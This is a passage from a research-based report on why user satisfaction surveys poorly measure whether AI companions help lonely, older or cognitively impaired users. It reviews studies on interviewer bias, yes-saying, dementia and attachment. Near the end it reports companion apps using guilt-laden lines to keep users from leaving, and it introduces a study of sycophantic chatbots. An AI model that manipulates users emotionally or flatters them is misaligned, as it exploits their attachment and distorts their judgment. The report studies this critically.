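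In the second experiment, with 250 men, the researchers spoiled one of the clips by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. The interviewer then claimed the spoiled clip as hers. For comparison, some participants saw the same two clips without her claiming either. Each cell in the table covers 50 people and lists how many preferred the interviewer's video, how many preferred the other, and how many saw no difference. In the last two rows, the first number is for the spoiled clip.

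| Participants and interviewer | Identical videos | Interviewer's video spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 / 7 / 8 | 27 / 19 / 4 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 / 9 / 22 | 18 / 29 / 3 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 38 / 2 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 / 14 / 12 | – |
| Drivers, interviewer claimed neither video | – | 4 / 38 / 8 |
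| Students, interviewer claimed neither video | – | 1 / 47 / 2 |

Drivers preferred the foreign interviewer's phone by 35 to 7, the fivefold bias for which the study is best known. The result for the degraded clip is more striking. Only 8% of drivers preferred it when the interviewer claimed neither clip as hers, but 54% did when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. Students were swayed less, with their preference for it rising from 2% to 20%.

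The general bias is well established, since chance would produce a split like 103 to 41 less than once in a thousand tries. The extra effect of a foreign interviewer is less certain. When the videos were identical, the gap between the two women's results among drivers could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and with the spoiled clip it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). There was also only one interviewer of each kind, and the drivers who met the foreigner also faced her translator. The difference could be due to her status, the translator's presence or something about these particular women.

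Many participants seem to have believed what they said. One student explained that the interviewer's player had a better frame rate, which reduced the blur, although the clips were identical. Another participant told the interviewer, "I've given you my honest opinion, so please don't be cross with me". Asking people to be honest, as the script did, therefore does little to help. Detailed reasons don't make a rating more trustworthy either, because people can find reasons for a preference that has no basis. Details are better evidence when they describe an event, as the Replika students' accounts of suicidal crises did.

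A woman who has lived with a robot for nine months has far more experience to base her answer on than a rickshaw driver who watched two clips, so an interviewer's hint should influence her less. But a change in loneliness is much harder to notice than a blurred picture, and she may fear losing the robot if she complains. Nobody has measured which of these matters more.

This illustration keeps the earlier assumption that 90% of the users a companion helps will say so. If 52% of those it doesn't help also say so, matching the overall share who preferred the interviewer's phone to an identical one, a favorable answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. If 70% do, as among the drivers who met the foreign interviewer, the ratio is 1.3. These are not estimates for companions, because preferring a phone is different from saying that a robot eased your loneliness, but they show that the same answer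 can be weaker evidence because of who asked for it.

### Calling a product new

People also favor products because they are new, or because someone says they are. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as color or font, and in whether they were labeled "old" or "new". The researchers rotated the labels and the order so that the cosmetic differences canceled out. As many as 77% of participants preferred the version labeled "new".

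The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Ratings of the chatbots followed participants' preferences rather than the label itself. Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than an identical one, apparently because having a favorite led them to see more quality in it. Their judgments were biased whether or not they were enthusiastic about technology.

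People also missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. Politeness is unlikely to explain this, but trying harder might. If expectations can change how well someone points a mouse, they can probably also change how someone feels. This is a fair defense of flattering answers. If the widow feels less lonely because she expected the robot to help, she really is less lonely for as long as the effect lasts.

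But her benefit may come from how enthusiastically someone presented the robot, and an agency could present a weekly phone call just as enthusiastically for much less money. Ma and colleagues also studied first use, when novelty appeals most, so their result is most relevant to surveys taken soon after a robot arrives.

### Yes-saying among people with intellectual disability

Much of the research on acquiescence, or yes-saying, comes from interviews with people who have an intellectual disability (often called a learning disability in Britain), meaning an IQ below about 70 and difficulty with everyday skills, both beginning before adulthood. In 1981 Sigelman and colleagues reported high rates of yes-saying among them and concluded that interviewers should generally avoid yes-no questions. Researchers have repeated that advice ever since, according to *The adaptation of self-report measures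 to the needs of people*, a review of 49 studies by Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues (2022).

An experiment by Rubin (1995), in *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, seems to support them. (The title uses the term of its time.) Rubin interviewed 115 adults about things people generally like, such as home and friends, and things they don't, such as prison and pain. He included three pairs of yes-no questions to detect people who always agree or always disagree, and only 15% of the participants answered all three pairs without contradicting themselves.

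That figure sounds worse than it is, because participants failed if they slipped on just one of three pairs. If everyone who slipped did so only once, an average of 28% of participants slipped on each pair. The average would be higher if some people slipped more than once. The failures also include people who said no to both questions in a pair.

Kooijmans and colleagues report mixed results from later attempts to confirm that yes-saying is more common in this group than in others, or that it rises as IQ falls. They add that some researchers consider both ideas refuted. One direct comparison found no difference in yes-saying between children with and without an intellectual disability.

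In a 2002 review of the evidence, the psychologists Finlay and Lyons argued that people often say yes because they don't know the answer or the question is too long or complicated. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, a study of 29 people in the north of England, describes a man whose support staff chose his clothes every morning. When the interviewer asked if he was happy with that, he said he was quite happy, but when she asked if he would rather pick his own, he said he would. A scorer would record a contradiction, but the man may have thought the first question was about whether he was happy in general.

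Another man, asked what a character in a story should do, said he didn't know. The interviewer pressed him with one option and then its opposite, and he agreed to both. He had given a good answer before she pressed him. A woman in the same study answered yes to four questions in a row about what couples may do together, which might have suggested that she would say yes to anything, but she answered the fifth question, about sex, with a firm no.

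Interviewers can also raise scores even when respondents don't say yes to everything. Antaki (1999), in *Interviewing persons with a learning disability*, examined transcripts of quality-of-life assessments and found that interviewers often softened the official questions out of sensitivity. The softened questions set a lower standard for a good life, so people could score highly on questions that nobody would ask a person without a disability. Antaki, Young and Finlay (2002), in *Shaping clients' answers*, found similar habits in five recorded interviews in which care staff asked clients about the quality of their service. They argue that the net effect was to prompt "better" answers. The five interviews show how this can happen, but they don't establish how often it happens or how many points it adds.

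A yes that comes from confusion is not evidence that a robot helped, whether the respondent or the question is to blame, but the remedy depends on which it is. If some people agree with everything by temperament, researchers can only measure the habit and correct for it, but they can write better questions if bad ones produce most of the yeses.

### Correcting for yes-saying

The correction is simple if the survey includes a reversed question. Suppose a share a of respondents agree with anything, and a share p of the rest agree because they mean it. The observed share of yes answers is then

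Y = a + (1 − a)p

When the question has exactly the opposite meaning, the yes-sayers agree again, along with everyone else who rejected the original, so the share of yes answers is

R = a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

Adding the two gives Y + R = 1 + a, so a = Y + R − 1. The corrected approval rate is p = (Y − a) / (1 − a).

In the survey by Broadbent and colleagues, 80% of respondents felt less lonely in ElliQ's company. The published questions were all worded so that agreement was favorable, so the survey can't be used to estimate a, the rate of yes-saying, and its value has to be assumed. Correcting for yes-saying lowers the 80% to 78% if a is 10% and to 69% if a is 35%, so at either rate yes-saying alone would not overturn the majority.

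This assumes that the yes-sayers' frank answers would split the same way as everyone else's. If all of them privately disagreed, true approval would be 70% at the lower rate of yes-saying and 45% at the higher one. Even at the higher rate, most respondents would still truly approve unless more than six in seven yes-sayers privately disagreed, which seems unlikely.

ElliQ's survey also puts an upper limit on a, the share of people who agree with anything. They would all have agreed that the robot helped them connect with others, and only 56% of users did, so a can't be above 56%. Even if a were 56%, the corrected figure for loneliness would be 55%. The correction affects the connection figure much more. It falls from 56% to 51% if a is 10%, and to 32% if a is 35%, so most users may not think that ElliQ helps them connect with others.

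The 10% and 35% are only illustrations. Yes-saying could be rarer than that among older people who live alone, and more common among users with failing memories. Even after the correction, p includes people who give the favorable answer out of courtesy as well as those who mean it. The correction also can't account for people who returned the robot or show whether users are right about what changed their loneliness.

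The formula also gives badly wrong results if the two questions aren't exact opposites. In the Verasight poll, 17% of chatbot users felt less lonely and 75% felt no different, which leaves about 8% who felt lonelier. If all these users honestly answered "Are you less lonely?" and "Are you lonelier?", Y + R − 1 would be −75%, because most of them would say no twice. With questions like these, it is safer to count the people who say yes to both.

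### When a care worker helps with the form

Many vulnerable users need someone to read the questions aloud or enter the answers. Koraal, a Dutch care organization, regularly asks the young people in its residential treatment facilities what they think of their care. Members of its client council, which includes young residents, found the results far more positive than what they heard from other residents. They suspected that the care workers who helped with the survey had influenced the answers.

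Kooijmans, Langdon and Moonen (2022), in *Assisting children and youth with completing self-report instruments introduces bias*, tested whether help with a satisfaction survey changes the answers. They randomly assigned 120 residents aged 11 to 23, most of whom had a mild or borderline intellectual disability, to fill in the survey alone, with a care worker, or with a research assistant they had never met. On a scale from 0 to 4, satisfaction averaged 2.49 among those who answered alone, 2.45 among those helped by a research assistant, and 2.88 among those helped by a care worker. Assistance in itself therefore made no detectable difference, but help from a care worker raised reported satisfaction.

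Even a gap of 0.39 could greatly change a headline figure. Half of the young people who answered with a care worker present scored 3 or more. Only about 22% of those who answered alone did, if their scores roughly follow a bell curve. An organization that published this percentage could therefore more than double it by having care workers sit in.

The researchers then asked 17 residents to explain the result. Almost all said that criticizing the care in front of a care worker could be daunting, and some feared making the worker angry, although very few could name a time when this had happened. Others didn't want to hurt the worker's feelings. The residents also depended on these workers, who arranged family visits and reported on their progress, which affected when they could go home. One 15-year-old worried that complaining would suggest he wasn't doing well.

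The care workers' presence seems to have inflated the scores, and the researchers lean toward this explanation without treating it as settled. Nobody knows the residents' true satisfaction, so the higher scores might be the accurate ones. Some of the 17 thought their peers would give unfairly low marks when alone or with a stranger, and one thought people left alone might give any answer just to finish. But residents seem less likely to answer carelessly with a stranger sitting beside them, and that group's scores almost matched those of the residents who answered alone.

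The residents had more reason to be tactful than they would in a survey about a robot, because some of the questions were about the care workers themselves. But an older person may depend just as heavily on the aide who installed the robot and visits every week. ElliQ presented its own survey, so users gave their answers to the same helper they were rating.

### Better questions and better questioners

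In their review of surveys for people with intellectual disability, Kooijmans and colleagues graded 74 recommendations by how much confidence the evidence deserves. They have high confidence in including questions that detect biased answering, such as reversed pairs. They have moderate confidence in phrasing every question positively because negative ones confuse people, which seems to rule out reversed pairs. Survey writers can follow both recommendations by using an opposite word instead of adding "not". The interviewer in the English study asked "Do you hate broccoli?" rather than "Do you not like broccoli?", although she found the wording oddly harsh.

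Either-or questions, such as "Are you lonelier or less lonely?", give people nothing to agree with, but some people repeat whichever option they heard last. Half of Rubin's participants showed signs of doing this on either-or and multiple-choice questions, although one wording, "usually satisfied or usually dissatisfied", did not produce this effect. Kooijmans and colleagues have low confidence in replacing yes-no questions with either-or ones.

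Switching the order of the options for half the respondents stops people who repeat the last option from favoring the product, but it doesn't recover the true approval rate. Suppose half of all users always repeat the last option, and 80% of the others sincerely choose "it helped". If "it helped" always comes last, the survey shows 90% approval. If it comes last for only half of the users, the survey shows 65%.

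In Rubin's experiment, a row of five faces, from happy to sad, produced the most accurate answers and the highest response rate. The review expresses only moderate confidence in pictures, partly because researchers have used so many different kinds and because a misread picture can make answers worse. It expresses high confidence in the simpler change of offering "don't know" as an answer. That option would have let the man in the English study stick with "don't know" instead of agreeing to both suggestions.

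Kooijmans and colleagues also have high confidence in using a neutral interviewer, though they cite only two studies for it and call for more research. The Koraal experiment adds direct evidence, since help from a stranger didn't raise the scores. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the product and to ask for facts more than opinions. An office on aging could hire an outside firm whose callers don't mention who supplied the robot.

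Strangers aren't always better interviewers. In rural Kenya, people admitted lying to interviewers from outside the community because they distrusted the interviewers' motives, and an 80-year-old who has had calls from fraudsters may be just as guarded. The young people at Koraal wanted a choice of helper. Several said they would speak most openly to a care worker they trusted, who could also act on their complaints. Some preferred trained peers, which the review describes as a promising option.

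Reversed questions, rotated options and pictures don't detect users who understand every question but answer positively to be kind. A survey could estimate how common this is by asking about something that never happened. If 30% of ElliQ users said they had enjoyed a monthly quiz that the robot doesn't offer, some would be misremembering and others would be agreeing out of habit or courtesy. Whatever the mix, the company would have a rough idea of how often its users praise things they haven't experienced.

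## What people with cognitive impairment can report about themselves

Many people with dementia or an intellectual disability can reliably tell a researcher how they feel today. Saying whether an AI companion has changed how they feel is much harder, because it takes memory and judgment, which these conditions often impair. A woman who can't remember last winter can't compare it with this one, even if she answers with complete honesty.

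### Five steps to an answer

Kooijmans's doctoral thesis on questionnaires for people with intellectual disability, *Why ask them?* (2025), describes answering as a series of steps: understanding the question, retrieving memories, making a judgment and reporting it. To answer "Has the companion made you less lonely?", the user has to make two judgments: how her loneliness now compares with her loneliness before, and what caused the difference. She can go wrong at either judgment or at any of the other three steps.

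People with intellectual disability often have trouble with the wording of survey questions. Kooijmans interviewed adults with a mild intellectual disability or a somewhat higher IQ about a standard questionnaire on everyday skills. One thought "weighing pros and cons" was about cooking, and others took "group or team" to mean their group home and its staff. People tended to guess what unfamiliar words meant instead of asking, so a misunderstood question can still produce a normal-looking answer. Dementia can also weaken language and attention, which makes long questions hard to follow.

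In Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, memory for recent events usually fails early. People with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory or thinking has measurably declined but who still manage daily life, can have the same trouble. They understand the question and answer fluently, so it is easy to overestimate what they can report. A user may know that she has a robot but not clearly remember her evenings before it came.

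A woman with memory loss who can't remember how she felt before her companion robot arrived can't tell whether she feels better now. To judge whether the robot caused a change, she must also remember what else changed. If her daughter began calling every day in the month the robot arrived, and she has forgotten the calls, she may credit the robot. She could also forget the evenings when it cheered her up and give it too little credit. A person with an intellectual disability may remember the periods before and after the robot arrived and still find it hard to reason about why they differed.

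People can also make mistakes when choosing an answer. The questionnaire that Kooijmans tested used a single scale from 0 to 3 for whether people could do something, whether they needed help and how often they did it. Many respondents considered only how often they did it and scored themselves too high. One item asked whether they refrained from hurting others. A man who never hurt anyone would answer "never", which lowered his score.

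### Being unaware of an impairment

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own impairment, caused by the brain disease or injury itself. It differs from denial, in which a person has some idea of the problem but can't bear to admit it. *Measurement of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* (Smith, Lamping and colleagues, 2005) describes problems of insight as common in dementia. Some patients are entirely unaware of their impairments, while others play them down.

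A woman with anosognosia may insist that her memory is excellent while accurately reporting that she is lonely. Her condition therefore undermines claims such as "the robot helps me remember my pills" more than it undermines reports of mood.

If people become less aware of their impairment as the disease advances, changes in their self-ratings can be misleading. Suppose a man's ability to look after himself falls by three points over a year, but his fading awareness adds four points to his own rating. His score rises by one point, and researchers without a comparison group could credit the companion with an improvement. Similar people without the companion would show the same false gain, so researchers could subtract it in a randomized trial.

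Self-ratings of quality of life often stay steady as dementia worsens. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, patients' ratings of their own quality of life showed no clear relationship with the severity of their dementia, though caregivers' ratings of the patients' quality of life fell as severity increased. Anosognosia (unawareness of one's own impairment) could explain this, but so could people adapting to their illness and continuing to enjoy their lives. Hoe, Katona and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the QOL-AD for measuring quality of life*, favor the second explanation and conclude that quality of life does not decline with cognition, but ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

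Researchers should also check whether a question is clear before they attribute an inflated answer to poor insight. In Kooijmans's study, 24% of answers to the original skills questionnaire were higher than people's own explanations justified, compared with 8% of answers to a rewritten version. Much of the apparent overconfidence may have been confusion about the questions, at least among people with mild intellectual disability.

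### How many people can answer at all

*Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* (2015) analyzes interviews with 11,391 adults who used disability services. Interviewers asked about their experiences and opinions, and nobody else could answer for them. Only 62.1% answered, understood the questions in the interviewer's judgment, and responded consistently. The other 4,320 or so did not meet all three criteria.

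Most people answered either nearly all of the questions or hardly any. Statisticians can fill scattered gaps by estimating from a person's other answers, but the people who answered hardly any questions gave too little to estimate from. People with milder disabilities, and those who communicated mainly by speech, were more likely to answer, so an average taken from such a survey mostly describes the more able users.

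Well over half of the respondents with intellectual disabilities gave usable answers, so surveying them is not pointless. But interviewers judged which answers were usable by impression, and a person can give consistent answers that are wrong. A question about what caused a change in loneliness would probably get fewer usable answers than questions about someone's own experiences and opinions.

### Self-ratings by stage of dementia

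Researchers often grade dementia with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, attention and language. Lower scores mean greater impairment. The studies here mostly use two questionnaires. The QOL-AD asks people to rate 13 aspects of their current situation, such as mood and health. The DEMQOL, which Smith and colleagues developed, has 28 questions, including whether the person feels lonely and has enough company.

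| Group | Questionnaire | Share who could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate dementia, MMSE 10 or above | DEMQOL | 68 of 79 (86%) |
| Severe dementia, MMSE below 10 | DEMQOL | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Severe dementia, MMSE below 12 | QOL-AD | 41 of 79 (52%) |
| Nursing home residents with severe impairment | QOL-AD | About 30%, with acceptable reliability |

The top two rows come from Smith and colleagues, the third from Hoe and colleagues, and the last from *Assessing quality of life of nursing home residents with dementia* (Crespo, Hornillos and Gómez, 2013), which covered 11 homes. The studies used different cutoffs for "severe", so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but far fewer people can finish a questionnaire once dementia is severe.

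Smith and colleagues recommend DEMQOL self-reports only for people who score 10 or more on the MMSE, and a caregiver version for those who score lower. An Australian guide, the Dementia Outcomes Measurement Suite's *Quality of Life Scales* (2016), makes the same division between mild to moderate and severe dementia. However, Hoe and colleagues found evidence that the QOL-AD gives valid results in people with MMSE scores from 3 to 11 who can complete it. They think it is unlikely to be useful below 3.

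People can complete a questionnaire and still give answers that vary at random. Researchers check for this by asking again before much is likely to have changed. In *Evaluating ‘living well’ with mild-to-moderate dementia* (Clare, Pentecost and colleagues, 2023), 45 people answered a ten-item questionnaire twice, about a week apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.755. The trial protocol *Goal-oriented cognitive rehabilitation in early-stage dementia* cites a similar retest reliability of 0.76 as good for the DEMQOL, a quality-of-life questionnaire. But that figure came from only ten people in the original field test, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94.

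A correlation of 0.755 is good enough for comparing groups but poor for judging one person. Scores in the study by Clare and colleagues had a standard deviation of 6.18 points. The random error in the difference between two scores from one person is then

6.18 × √(2 × (1 − 0.755)) ≈ 4.3 points

A user's score would have to change by about 8.5 points, or 1.96 times that error, before anyone could be 95% confident that she had really changed. In a group of 100 users, most of these errors cancel out, so the average score would have to change by only about 0.85 points.

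A person who agrees with everything would also get a perfect retest correlation. All ten items in this questionnaire are positive statements, and the median response to each was "agree", so habitual agreement could have raised the scores. It can't fully explain them, because people with higher scores also scored lower for depression and loneliness on other questionnaires. Scores didn't depend detectably on performance on a memory and thinking test either.

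### Why questions about the present hold up better

These reliability figures all come from questions about how life is now or has been lately. The QOL-AD covers the person's current situation and the DEMQOL covers the last week, according to *Health-Related Quality-of-Life Assessment in Dementia*. Nine people with dementia helped design the questionnaire that Clare and colleagues tested, and chose to ask about feelings at the time of answering. That people can answer such questions consistently is weak evidence that they can answer "Has the robot made you less lonely?"

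A user can say how lonely she is today as long as she can understand the question, notice a feeling and pick an answer. Researchers can then estimate whether the companion helped by comparing her answers with her earlier scores and with a comparison group, so a trial can use answers from people who couldn't explain, or even remember, what the trial was about.

The UCLA Loneliness Scale doesn't entirely avoid the memory problem. *Evaluating measures to assess loneliness in autistic adults* points out that the scale sets no time period for people's answers. Someone with a failing memory may answer from that afternoon's mood. "Do you feel lonely today?" is easier to answer, but the answer will vary more from day to day. Some of the people Clare and colleagues questioned said their own answers would vary in this way.

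That variation is tolerable if it is random, but it biases the comparison if the researcher always asks companion users at the end of a pleasant conversation with the companion and asks the comparison group on an ordinary morning.

### The case for asking anyway

The ethical argument for including people with cognitive impairment in research is that they have a right to be heard when agencies make decisions about their homes and care. In practice, other people often decide for them whether they take part. During his research, Kooijmans found that caregivers and others sometimes kept people out of studies because they thought taking part would be too hard or stressful. In many of these cases, nobody had discussed it with the person.

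Asking someone else instead of the person also weakens the evidence, because others can't see how a person feels. Kooijmans cites a study in which caregivers and relatives reported mental health problems in 24% of people with intellectual disabilities, while almost 68% of those people reported such problems themselves. Researchers still sometimes give a self-report questionnaire to a caregiver. The review *Adapting Measures of Anxiety and Mood Disorders for Use with Autistic Adults* counts 12 instances in which researchers changed who answers, mostly without stating a reason. Crespo and colleagues argue that even when impairment is severe, researchers should ask the person first and turn to others only if that fails.

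Including everyone in a trial also has a drawback, because random answers shrink the measured difference between the groups. If 30% of participants answer at random, a true difference of four points will look like 2.8, and a small trial may miss it. This is a good reason to report results separately for people who seem to understand the questions, but not to exclude the others, since they will be among the people who get the product.

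### What adapted questionnaires achieve

Simpler wording is the best supported of the usual adaptations. Kooijmans and his colleagues rewrote 30 items of the skills questionnaire with help from people who have intellectual disabilities, shortened the instructions and split the confusing scale into two steps. In the interviews, the share of answers that showed good understanding rose from 65% to 86%. Only 18 people completed the original and 17 the new version. They all saw the original first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

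Rewriting the questionnaire also brought people's average ratings of their own skills closer to their caregivers' ratings, but it hardly changed who scored high or low. People's old and new scores correlated at 0.90, and their correlation with caregivers' scores was 0.64 before the rewrite and 0.61 after. Caregivers can be wrong, and the sample is tiny. Still, a questionnaire that people understand better may not be much better at distinguishing those with stronger skills from those with weaker ones.

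An adapted loneliness scale gets many more answers from people with intellectual disabilities. *Responsiveness to self-report questions about loneliness* (2014) compares the UCLA scale with one designed for this group, using 56 older adults, 40 of whom had an intellectual disability. According to Kooijmans, the response rate among those with mild to moderate disabilities was 83% on the adapted scale and 25% on the UCLA scale. But a higher response rate doesn't show that the additional answers are accurate, and researchers can't easily compare scores on the adapted scale with those of the general population.

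Rewording survey questions doesn't remove every difficulty. In *Item Understanding of Common Quality of Life Measures*, Beck, Terhorst and colleagues tested questionnaires with young autistic adults who did not have an intellectual disability. The participants understood the simplified versions better, but some were still confused by questions about social relationships, which are the questions a study of AI companions most needs.

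The evidence that pictures help is weaker than their popularity suggests. Kooijmans combined earlier experiments on adding pictures to simple text and found no evidence that the pictures improved comprehension, either for people with intellectual disabilities or other poor readers. The experiments were low quality, so pictures may still help in some cases. People may also like having them. In his own study, seven of the eight people he consulted wanted photographs beside the answers.

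Some researchers offer fewer possible answers. The trial *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability* used "yes", "somewhat" and "no", printed on separate cards. Having fewer options makes answering easier but can hide progress, because someone who goes from very lonely to fairly lonely might say "yes" both times when asked if they are lonely.

Screening questions test whether a person understands the task before the real questions begin. One dementia questionnaire that Smith and colleagues reviewed requires people to pass two of three. Screening removes unreliable answers by excluding the people who fail, so the survey then describes a more able group, and researchers should report how many failed.

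Short questions asked repeatedly may suit people with poor memories best, since each one concerns only the present. The statistical case is strong. If a single answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The least stable item that Clare and colleagues tested had a retest correlation of 0.378. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging answers from four occasions would raise the reliability to about 0.71. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the person's underlying state stays the same. Repetition can't correct a recurring misunderstanding or a habit of saying yes.

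### When the product reaches people the study left out

Studies of self-report mostly cover people with milder impairments. A review by Kooijmans and colleagues found that researchers usually required a certain level of speech or comprehension, which excluded many people with more than a mild intellectual disability. Researchers who rely on questionnaires in a companion trial have the same incentive to enroll only people who pass a memory test. People can also be excluded without a rule, as some of the 105 ElliQ users who didn't answer the company's survey may have been if they found it too difficult.

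If a study excludes people with dementia, an agency that offers the companion to every isolated older person will reach many people unlike those studied. Smith and colleagues cite European surveys, now decades old, in which 13% of people aged 80 to 84 and 22% of those aged 85 to 89 had dementia. Suppose a trial without such people finds that a companion robot lowers loneliness by four points, and an agency gives it to 100 people in their late eighties, 22 of whom have dementia. If the robot does nothing for those 22, the average benefit is 3.1 points. If it makes them four points lonelier, perhaps because its voice confuses or frightens them, the average benefit is still 2.2 points, and the program looks like a success.

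The robot might instead help people with dementia more than anyone else. It can answer the same question twenty times without getting irritated, which few relatives can do. A trial that excluded people with dementia can't show which happens.

Some users will also develop dementia after they enroll. A man who scored 24 on the MMSE when his robot arrived may be unable to complete the questionnaire two years later, and if researchers drop him from the results, they will miss his decline. They could prepare by also collecting another kind of evidence on every user from the start, such as a caregiver's observations. If they wait until he can no longer answer, they will have no earlier observations for comparison.

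## Attachment and whether approval tracks welfare

A user with a good memory, answering a clear question in private, may still overrate an AI companion because she has grown fond of it. Her fondness may be one of the best things she has gained from the companion, but it also gives her a reason to praise it whether or not her life has improved.

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean a person's bond with someone they turn to for comfort and would be distressed to lose. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes four signs of it: staying close, distress at separation, seeking comfort when upset, and drawing enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of life. He argues that users of AI companions show all four, but concedes that the evidence is most tentative for the last. Of the four, that sign is the closest to a welfare outcome.

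### How a bond could distort a rating

Affection can make users protective of their companions. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Such users may also feel disloyal ticking "disagree" on a survey. Some companies design their apps to play on these feelings. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" The tactics increased engagement, but that doesn't show that they raise ratings, since a guilt trip could just as easily annoy users.

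Attachment can also strengthen a user's fear that she will lose the companion if she complains. The closest experimental evidence is the Dutch study in which young people in residential care reported more satisfaction when a care worker they depended on sat with them. Researchers have shown that many users would be distressed to lose an AI companion, but the claim that this distress changes their survey answers rests on research about bonds between people.

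Users may also rate a companion highly to justify the time they have already spent on it. In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put women through an embarrassing initiation before they could join a discussion group, and these women rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had joined easily. A man who has turned down invitations to spend 300 evenings talking to a chatbot has a similar motive to decide that the evenings were worth it. The analogy is imperfect, because the initiation was unpleasant and most people enjoy chatting to a companion. It probably fits best where users have paid a lot or given something up.

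People can want something more than they enjoy it, and researchers have tested this mechanism more directly on AI. Research on addiction separates "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually move together, but a gambler can increasingly want to play a machine he enjoys less and less. If that happened with companions, heavy use would be a poor sign of enjoyment, let alone of welfare. A survey question such as "Would you miss it?" might then measure how much users want the companion rather than how much they enjoy it.

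### A month with warm and cold chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's liking for a chatbot can diverge from their wanting to use it. They varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people by identifying a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and adding or subtracting it in measured amounts. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal.

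The researchers enrolled 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that had one of five levels of warmth and either did or did not remember earlier conversations. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy debates. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation, answered questions about attachment once a week, and completed standard scales of loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and well-being at the start and end.

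| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | 7.4 points higher |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No detectable difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | 6.0 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | 5.8 points higher |
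| Emotional health after a month | No detectable difference (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | No detectable difference (0.04 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

People liked the warm chatbots more and grew more attached to them, but were no healthier. The intervals suggest that any undetected benefit was small. For example, if loneliness scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be one point. The moderately warm version scored highest on both liking and attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

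The warm versions also lost much of their extra appeal. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting and liking diverging. But the rise came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it seems to reflect sadness at a goodbye at least as much as a growing craving. The greater intention to seek AI companionship in future is better evidence, since it is closer to wanting in the theory's sense.

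The researchers also tried to measure attachment without relying on what people said about it. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who reached this point, 44% stayed. Their odds of staying were twice those of a separate group who had talked to the chatbot in only one session. On average, though, users of the warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also did so.

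Over the month, about 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder about leaving it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. This classification counts any rise or fall, however slight. Liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so 28% would show the pattern by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share was lower because liking and sadness tended to move in the same direction. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. It was about nine points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a cold one.

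In the first session, people who discussed their emotional lives found the chatbot more likeable and engaging than people who discussed politics did. A month later, their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they had rated the chatbot about four points less helpful on average. In both comparisons, helpfulness ratings differed in the same direction as the health scales, while early likeability ratings did not. With only two comparisons, this agreement could easily be luck, but asking users whether a chatbot was helpful may be less misleading than asking whether they liked it.

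This trial can't show that companions are useless, because it mainly compares one chatbot with another. The four-week chatbot trial with 981 participants has the same limitation, since everyone in it used AI. Kirk and colleagues did compare their participants with people who had only one session, and found that a month of emotional conversations made no detectable difference to emotional health. But people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. Lonely people who seek out a companion might also gain more or be hurt more than these participants, who were ordinary adults doing a paid task. The trial does show how little a satisfaction figure would have revealed, since 93% of participants agreed at the end that they had enjoyed the study.

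### Flattery and the ratings it earns

Users' approval can fail to track good outcomes even before they have had time to bond with a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

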